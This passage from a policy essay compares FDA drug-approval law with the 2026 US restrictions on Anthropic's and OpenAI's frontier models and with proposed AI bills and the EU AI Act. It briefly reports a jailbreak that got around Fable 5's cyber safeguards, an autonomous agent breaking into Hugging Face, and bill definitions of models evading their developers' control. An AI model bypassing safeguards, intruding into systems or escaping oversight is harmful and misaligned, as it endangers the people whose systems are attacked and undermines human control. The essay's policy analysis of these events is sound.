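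### Who can challenge an approval

Only the applicant can use the drug statute's special appeal. Anyone else has to sue under general administrative law and show standing, the right to bring the case. In federal court, this requires a concrete injury that the government's decision caused or will soon cause, and that a judge could remedy. People who want a drug can often meet this test. The patients in the phenformin case were about to lose their treatment. In the Plan B case, the plaintiffs included girls who could not buy the pill without a prescription, and Korman twice rejected the government's argument that the plaintiffs lacked standing.

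A court challenge is much harder for people who think the FDA should not have approved a drug. In 2022 a group of doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the FDA's approval of the abortion drug mifepristone and its later decisions to make the drug easier to obtain. A judge in Texas ruled for them in April 2023. Their *Conditional Cross Cert Petition* (2023) records that the Supreme Court put that ruling on hold two weeks later, and that an appeals court upheld part of it in August.

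In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously ended the case because the plaintiffs, a group of doctors and medical associations, lacked standing. They did not prescribe or take mifepristone, and the FDA had not required them to do anything. The doctors feared having to treat women with complications against their consciences, but federal law already allowed them to refuse. The associations had spent money opposing the drug, but that did not give them standing either. The justices did not decide whether the FDA had assessed the drug's safety properly.

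FDA officials therefore face a greater risk of a lawsuit when they refuse a drug than when they approve one, although a competitor that will lose sales may be able to challenge an approval. Officials also have reason to be careful about approvals because deaths from an approved drug can bring public anger and hearings in Congress. Still, if a court hears mostly from disappointed applicants, the FDA will learn from the court's rulings mostly where it has been too strict.

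This imbalance could be greater for AI because, while a patient can usually decline a drug, a dangerous model might harm people who never used it. Before any harm occurred, a court would probably consider their fears too general or speculative to support a lawsuit. A legislature could let them petition the regulator and require a written answer, as the Health Research Group could with phenformin. It could not simply give everyone the right to sue, because the Constitution requires a concrete injury.

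## How did the US government restrict AI models in 2026?

The drug statute sets limits on the FDA, but Congress had passed no comparable law for frontier models when the Trump administration began restricting them in 2026. Officials instead relied on requests to companies and on export controls, which exist mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals.

### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary order

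In April the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company did not release it widely. The White House began preparing an executive order on such models. In early May Kevin Hassett, director of the president's National Economic Council, said that models should be proven safe "just like an FDA drug", but the White House soon softened his remark.

Donald Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony that day. He told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). The leaked draft was milder than his remark suggests. It asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch, and it ruled out mandatory licensing.

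Trump signed a revised order on June 2. The access period had shrunk to a maximum of 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary framework and a classified process for measuring what models can do in cybersecurity. It says that nothing in the order authorizes a mandatory licensing or pre-clearance requirement for AI models.

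Some accounts, such as King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, say the 30 days come before public release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* instead says they come before release to "other trusted partners", who would also get the model early. On either reading, the order lets officials examine a model that a company chooses to submit, but gives them no power to refuse it.

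### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against its use for hacking. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, Anthropic could not give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence from the Commerce Department, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

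The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Because it could not reliably check its users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick eased the controls on June 26 in a second letter, which dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The exemption extended to the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the requirements again (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after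 block*). The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

### The legal ground

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), explains that such a notice takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would require. The department had previously used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China.

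After Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the two legal provisions Lutnick had cited. One is a regulation on exports to military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the interim-control power before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

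The regulation concerns users from a defined group of countries, so it is an awkward basis for an order covering every foreign national. It is also doubtful whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. A user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department had classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

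The government had some arguments for treating access to a model as an export. Through distillation, a foreign laboratory can train its own model on a very large number of another model's responses, so access may give away some of the underlying technology. Rozenshtein adds that an answer explaining how to attack a computer system might itself count as controlled technology. He found the legal framework plausible on its face, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay called the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". After *Loper Bright*, a court would have to decide for itself what the statute means by an export.

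Even if Lutnick had the power, the provisions gave developers little warning. The drug statute lists defects that a company can check for in its own application, but the export regulation is about who might use a technology and for what purpose. Anthropic could hardly have used it to work out how strong Fable's safeguards had to be.

### The evidence and the reasons

According to Reuters, which saw the letter, Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. He did not say which military uses he feared, and Gizmodo reports that he did not mention cybersecurity.

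The government publicly defended the controls mainly on cybersecurity grounds. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that made a cyber weapon operable. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and imposed the controls only after the company refused. Reddie identifies the source as a researcher at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, and says the findings reached officials through Amazon's chief executive.

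The two explanations are compatible, because a foreign intelligence service might use a jailbreak to attack American computers. But Lutnick did not make that connection in the letter. If this had been a drug refusal, a court could not have upheld it based on Sacks's later explanation.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account of the evidence. The company wrote that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the method was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, but more than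 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

Some important claims come from people whom reporters did not name:

- An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official also wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks.
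- A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities, as reported by Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.
- A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

Anthropic confirmed in its statement that it tested Fable's safeguards with the government, but did not mention an approval or a request to withdraw the model. If officials did approve the release, they may have changed their minds because of the Amazon report, which would be a legitimate reason to act. The FDA can also withdraw a drug because of new evidence, but it must normally give written grounds and offer a hearing first.

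The public saw the first letter only because someone gave it to reporters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government does not publish such notices. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, when officials first warned Anthropic, and what it would take to lift the controls. A drug company would have received an answer to the last question in the FDA's complete response letter.

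### Who could reconsider the decision

Anthropic could apply to the Commerce Department for a licence. The department's general rules also allow companies to appeal many export decisions to its under secretary for industry and security. But that official, Jeffrey Kessler, works for Lutnick, so he would have been reviewing his superior's decision. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler later told a House committee that there had been no review by other government departments and that the law did not require one.

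In practice, Anthropic negotiated with the government. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the talks as intense and daily. Lutnick justified easing the restrictions by citing "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards", but he did not specify what either involved. Other developers therefore could not learn from his explanation how to avoid the same treatment.

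A court could review the order, but on fewer grounds than it could review a drug refusal. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including that law's requirement to give reasons and its provision for arbitrary-and-capricious review. Judges can still consider whether officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reports. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its statutory powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, which would let it argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

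In a separate dispute, a federal judge ruled against the government after examining its evidence. In February and March, the administration had declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and the government had to submit the administrative record behind its actions. Judge Rita Lin called that record "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She ruled on August 27 that the designation was unlawful and that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

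Lin's ruling and Pete Hegseth's reaction make it more reasonable to suspect that officials acted from the same motives in June, though the ruling doesn't prove it. Hegseth, who headed the military during the dispute, welcomed the export controls as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. But the government also restricted Anthropic's main rival within two weeks, which counts against the idea that it was only punishing Anthropic.

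### GPT-5.6 and the requests that followed

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 generally available in late June. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration asked the company to stagger the release because of security concerns. On June 26, OpenAI opened the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff in an internal memo that officials were approving access customer by customer. Officials reportedly considered the model about as capable as Anthropic's.

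OpenAI complied but said such vetting should not become the default, because it kept useful tools from people who defend computer systems. The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8, twelve days after the limited one.

The government apparently issued no order to OpenAI, so there is little to say about grounds or appeals. OpenAI had agreed to a request, so it had no refusal to challenge in court. A drug company whose application stalls can at least demand a formal decision. OpenAI could have released the model anyway, but it would have risked an order like the one Anthropic had just received.

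In early July Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, said the administration would not require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). In August the White House completed the voluntary framework the June order had called for, but did not publish it. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, an opinion column, says the government was asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

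Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers until it had taken steps to secure US systems, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access to American computing power, described in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The rule covers advanced chips, not models.

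The administration also relied on a voluntary accord that six technology companies had signed in September. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked Congress to let the government halt the development of dangerous models. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Anthropic was postponing work on a new model by at least six weeks, but that was the company's own decision.

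### Two critics and the argument from urgency

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, opposes FDA-style approval for AI because it expects companies to capture the regulator and politicians to punish their enemies. But it concluded that the White House's informality in 2026 made its system "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". Cato considers the FDA better constrained because the agency follows an established process and must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, while Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House over unpublished standards.

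Vanda waited a long time for a hearing, so Cato overstates the protection when it writes that the FDA's procedure "guarantees due process". But Vanda did have a detailed letter to answer and a statute to cite in court.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, argues that the government now decides which standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use them. It considers the export controls an implicit threat to every other developer. The evidence for this is mostly the timing of OpenAI's compliance, but Altman also publicly called the limited launch "bad news", so the company was not eager to comply. The Center fears that a president could use the same informal power to favour a company in which his family had invested.

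The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts when a president uses that power, and possibly to provide for a congressional override. Bills introduced in 2026 include some of these ideas.

The administration's best defence is that it could not wait. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks claimed, attackers could have used it while lawyers prepared for a hearing, and a detailed public explanation might have taught more people the method. The *Semafor* column adds that the science of testing models is too immature for settled standards, and that the government has good reason to keep some knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities private.

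Under drug law, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend a hazardous drug first and offer the company a hearing afterwards. Urgency could therefore justify Lutnick's Friday-evening letter, but it is a poor reason for denying Anthropic any right to a written explanation or a quick hearing over the next 18 days, even if officials had to keep the technical details confidential.

Under the test that the court accepted for phenformin, officials would also have had to weigh the harm to people who relied on the models for cyber defence, and consider whether a narrower measure could have protected the public. Both were weak points in the government's case, though Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw would help on the second. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, switching off Fable would have done little to reduce the danger.

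## What grounds, reasons and appeals do AI laws and bills provide?

When US officials restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, no AI statute specified what they had to prove or who could overrule them. By the end of 2026, members of Congress and Anthropic had drafted laws that would do so, and the European Union already had such a law.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model by emergency order. Under the AEGIS Act, a draft by Anthropic, only a federal judge could order a suspension. The text of AEGIS is not public, but Politico obtained a copy, and the Indian magazine Business Today summarised Politico's report.

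The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10. The EU's AI Act has been law since 2024. Its Article 93 lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model or have it withdrawn, and Article 94 gives the developer procedural rights.

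### Stopping a model or approving it

Under the FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS draft, a developer could release a model without the government's permission. Officials could intervene only if the model posed an imminent danger on a very large scale. This power is closer to the one to suspend a drug as an imminent hazard than to the FDA's approval procedure. But the FDA reviews a drug before anyone sells it, whereas a model could reach the public before any official had examined it. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed outside assessors, but neither the assessors nor the Commerce Department could withhold permission for a release. It would also make every frontier developer publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time of release.

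The American AI Security Act comes nearest to approval regulation. According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before its first release and again after substantial modifications. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. But they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, whereas a drug company has to wait for approval.

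| Feature | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AEGIS draft (as reported) | American AI Security Act (as reported) | EU AI Act, Articles 93 and 94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release by default | Allowed | Allowed | Barred during the review | Allowed |
| Ground for stopping a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent danger on a similar scale | NSA recommendations not carried out | Restriction is "necessary and appropriate" |
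| Burden of proof | Government | Government, since it must apply to the judge | Not reported | Commission, by implication |
| Written reasons | Required | Not reported | Not reported | Required |
| Publication | Final orders, with redactions | Not reported | Not reported | Not required by these articles |
| Deadline | Orders last 45 days, then 90 | None reported for the judge | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | None for the Commission |
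| If the government misses it | The order lapses | Not reported | Release allowed | Not applicable |
| Hearing | Before the Secretary or a designated officer | Before the judge | Not reported | A chance to comment, normally beforehand |
| Court | D.C. district court, after a final order | D.C. district court, before any suspension | Not reported | EU General Court, after the decision |

The American AI Security Act may provide the protections left blank in its column. If it doesn't mention them, a developer could probably still challenge the NSA's final decision in court under general administrative law.

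### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

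- giving help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes both lawful activity by the federal government and information that people can find in similar form outside a foundation model.

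That last exception would not have helped Anthropic in June, when the company argued that other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Those models were themselves foundation models, which the exception does not count as sources. But the item on weapons covers only help that is "not publicly available", and the bill does not specify whether a rival's public model makes such help available. A developer could argue that it does, and a court would have to settle the point.

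The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because "present or impending" describes the risk rather than the harm, the Secretary could argue that a model meets this definition today even if a disaster is years away. In the phenformin case, by contrast, the court asked whether serious harm was likely before the ordinary proceedings could end. Congress could adopt a similar test by requiring that the harm itself be likely within a stated period. The bill also sets no probability threshold for "foreseeable" or "material", which will make the ground hard to test.

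The Secretary would not have to weigh a model's benefits either. The bill requires outside assessors to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the finding required for an emergency order concerns only the risk. Califano had to consider the patients who would lose phenformin, whereas the Secretary's finding would not have to account for a hospital that depended on a suspended model. The Secretary could still decide not to issue an order or could exempt some users from it.

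The AEGIS draft uses the same figures as the FRONTIER Act but lists fewer dangers. According to Business Today, the risk would have to come from cyberattacks, the creation of biological weapons or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft's language comes from California laws, including SB 53, which covers frontier models.

The reported grounds in the American AI Security Act are much looser. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and would then make recommendations. A developer could hardly predict what the NSA would recommend, whereas a drug company can check its application against a list of defects before submitting it. The Commerce Department would write regulations for the reviews, which could narrow the NSA's discretion.

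EU law is broader still. The AI Act covers "systemic risk", which includes serious harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, without requiring a minimum number of deaths. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The Commission can demand safety measures if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Article 93 does not apply this condition to the Commission's stronger power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission need only consider such a step necessary and appropriate, although a general principle of EU law also requires the step to be proportionate.

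### The dispute over 50 deaths or $1 billion

No recent incident involving AI agents has caused harm on the scale that the FRONTIER Act and AEGIS require. In July 2026, for example, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Such incidents have intensified the debate over where to set the limit, according to Business Today.

The figures describe a risk, so the government could act before 50 people died. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the Secretary could issue an order if there was evidence that the same model might next disable a hospital network, for example. But a break-in that did little damage might not provide the evidence the Secretary would need.

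The single-incident requirement excludes more harm than the numerical thresholds do. Phenformin killed patients one at a time, so a rule like this would not have covered it. If a model helped criminals commit 1,000 separate thefts of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold.

There is a good argument for a high threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary could stop a model before any hearing, and for several weeks a court could consider only constitutional objections. With a low threshold, an official who disliked a company could stop its model over ordinary fraud or a minor security flaw, which other laws already cover. The argument is weaker for AEGIS, because a judge would examine the government's case before anything happened to the model. Congress could reasonably accept a lower threshold if a judge had to approve each suspension.

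The threshold also matters because both texts would limit what states can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The bill describes outside audits as including checks on whether a developer has obtained any approval that a state requires before release, so a state would have trouble setting up its own FDA-style approval process for AI.

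The bill grew from a June draft with a broader override of state laws, which unions and safety advocates opposed. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state lawmakers a backstop while Congress had stalled. Technology groups reply that different rules in each state make compliance too burdensome. Two industry associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

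Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order them to slow or shut down a system. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not cover a similar event, because that breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act does expressly cover a developer's internal use of a model, but only for risks above its threshold.

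### What an order would have to explain

Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter of June 12 gave no specific details of the danger. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would have to describe "with reasonable particularity" the acts or circumstances that create the risk. It would also have to specify:

- the models and activities it restricts, and the date by which the developer must comply;
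- the conditions on which the Secretary will lift it;
- any correction that would remove the danger, if one exists.

These requirements resemble those for the FDA's complete response letter, but they also oblige the Secretary to lift the order if the developer meets the conditions. The Secretary must also lift it, in whole or in part, to the extent that the risk has passed. A developer could apply for this at any time and receive a written answer within 14 days. Under drug law, by contrast, a company that fixes every defect in its letter can still receive another letter listing new ones.

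The Secretary could limit an order to certain users, purposes or safeguards. In June, for example, the government could have required Anthropic to disable one cybersecurity function while leaving the rest of Fable 5 in use. An order would normally cover later versions of the same model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it through small changes or distillation.

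The Secretary has less to explain in a provisional order, which needs only a "preliminary basis", than in a final order, which needs a written finding with the facts and the main reasons. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both by explaining in writing that the danger is too imminent. In an urgent case, the Secretary could therefore act on a Friday evening, as Lutnick did, but would still owe the company an explanation.

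The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making the finding, but only "if the Secretary has published methods" that bear on it, and Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any. A Secretary who published none could therefore issue final orders without a formal assessment. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing testing methods.

The public would see final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. The Secretary could remove trade secrets and sensitive security information, but would have to describe and justify each redaction. The bill does not require publication of provisional orders, which would go to four congressional committees within three days. A model could therefore become unavailable for up to 45 days without an official public explanation, though the developer would know the reasons and could presumably disclose most of them.

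Article 94 of the EU's AI Act takes its rules from Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, a general law on product inspections. A decision must state its exact grounds. The authority must send it to the company without delay and explain how and by when the company can challenge it. These rules are much shorter than the FRONTIER Act's and do not require the Commission to explain how the company can get the restriction lifted. Article 93 partly makes up for this by letting the Commission discuss its concerns with the developer first. If the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

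### Who would hear the developer

A developer that received a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would have ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The Act's wording, that the Secretary "shall hold such hearing", is stronger than the drug statute's "opportunity for a hearing", so refusing a hearing, as the FDA did with Vanda, would be much harder to defend.

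The developer would see all the information the Secretary had relied on, and the government would bear the burden of proof. A drug company, by contrast, has to prove that its drug is safe and effective. Both arrangements make sense, because a company seeking approval can reasonably be required to supply the evidence, while an official who stops a model already in use is making an accusation and should have to support it.

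The bill is less clear about how heavy the government's burden would be. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes it as the burden of justifying the order. The bill requires "adequate evidence" to support the order, but section 8 does not define "adequate". It could mean evidence that the danger is more likely than not, or only that officials have some credible evidence of it.

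The hearing's main weakness is that the Secretary who issues the order also conducts the hearing, or picks the officer who does, and makes the final decision. Section 8 does not require an administrative law judge or mention cross-examination. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but appoints that official and can ignore the advice. If the bill had been law in June, Lutnick could have restricted Fable 5, chosen the hearing officer and ruled on his own order. The FDA's commissioner also makes the final decision after a drug hearing, but only after an independent judge has written an initial one.

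Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The developer could then challenge the final order only in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside as arbitrary and capricious or otherwise unlawful. Either side could appeal to the federal appeals court there. The order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless a court suspended it. A developer that defied a final order could not defend itself by arguing that the order was invalid. It would face civil penalties of up to $10 million for each violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, and a person who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

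Before a final order expired, the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals. Each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts, but the bill provides no new hearing. A developer could challenge each renewal in court or apply to have the order lifted. Without those options, repeated emergency orders could amount to a ban.

AEGIS would involve a judge much earlier. Even if the Commerce Department decided that a model posed an imminent risk, it would have to ask the same district court to suspend the model. Such a rule would have forced Lutnick to persuade a judge before Anthropic switched off Fable 5. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in the rule, but it would protect Anthropic's competitors too. Going to court would take time, because although judges can rule on emergency requests quickly, they would first need enough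 technical evidence to tell a serious jailbreak from a minor one. If they simply trusted the government's experts in urgent cases, the rule would protect developers less than it seems to.

Under the EU's rules, the authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to comment before it decides. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the decision. The company has no right to a trial-like hearing with witnesses. Under Article 93, the Commission makes "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer could ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision, though going to court would not automatically suspend the decision.

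### What happens when time runs out

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with one possible extension of 30 days. If the government did not complete the review in time, the developer could release the model. This would revive the principle of the 1938 drug law, which gave the FDA about 60 days to review a new drug.

FDA officials found ways to keep doubtful drugs from being approved automatically when time ran out, and NSA reviewers under pressure could do the same with this deemed approval. They could claim that a developer had not given them full access and that the 30 days had therefore not begun. A clear rule on when the period starts would help with this. Reviewers could also send a long list of precautionary recommendations on the last day, which a requirement to justify each recommendation would help discourage.

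If the NSA missed its deadline, a dangerous model might reach the public unexamined. Gottheimer's bill allows that risk in order to limit delay. In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, he said the aim was not to stop AI or stifle innovation. He also rejects leaving the reviews to companies. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he complained that the voluntary system "lacks real teeth". He told an audience in November that private testers lack the security clearances to replace the government.

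The FRONTIER Act also makes delay count against the government, but by ending a restriction. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue another against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different. This would stop officials from keeping a model offline through repeated temporary orders without a full finding.

### Making the procedure the only one

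Procedural rights offer little protection if officials can use another power that doesn't include them. The FRONTIER Act therefore makes section 8 the only way any federal official, "including the President", may limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any attempt to do so another way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. AEGIS would likewise bar other federal agencies from halting a model on their own.

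Whether this clause would have prevented the June export controls depends on the government's reason for them. Lutnick's letter cited access by foreign military-intelligence users, not a catastrophic risk. A future Secretary could write the same letter and argue that section 8 did not apply. The bill partly addresses this by covering actions that rest on catastrophic risk "in whole or in substantial part". Anthropic could have cited Sacks's public claims about a working cyber weapon as evidence that the real reason was different. It would still have had to prove this, and also that the danger officials had in mind was large enough to meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

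The clause would help a company in OpenAI's position less. It covers any action that has the effect of "conditioning" a release, which is broad enough to include official pressure. But OpenAI agreed to a request, and it would not change much if a court declared the request unenforceable. The clause might still help indirectly, since a company could refuse more confidently if it knew that officials could carry out a threat only through section 8.

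### Where the texts stood at the end of 2026

Of the four sets of rules, only the EU's is in force. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four other sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, one of the four, saying the bill focuses only on a handful of companies. That is true of its most demanding audits, but an emergency order could apply to any developer that had trained a frontier model, whatever its revenue. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) calls the bill the strongest federal proposal yet but says it is unlikely to fully satisfy either safety advocates or big technology companies.

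Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Republican leaders were less eager. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and Trump as calling the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

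Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterm elections. On November 19 Trahan outlined a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The published accounts do not mention any change to emergency orders, and Trahan had not released a text by November 26.

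The override was an obstacle for other Democrats too. Broadband Breakfast reports that Ted Lieu would reject a bill that stopped states from setting stricter standards. Lieu is a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, and House Democrats elected him caucus chair in November. He was drafting his own testing and auditing bill. The American AI Security Act was before two House committees, and AEGIS was still a company's proposal.

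Bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January, and their sponsors must introduce them again. From January the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

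## Could a law state grounds for refusing an AI model that evidence can settle?

A list of grounds for refusal restrains a regulator only if there is an agreed way to tell whether a ground applies. Doctors know which tests reveal liver damage, and statisticians can estimate how often a drug will cause it, so the FDA and a company can argue over the same data. If an AI law let officials refuse a model for posing a catastrophic risk, and no test could confirm or rule out that risk, officials could refuse almost any model and a court would have little to check.

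### Counterparts to the drug grounds

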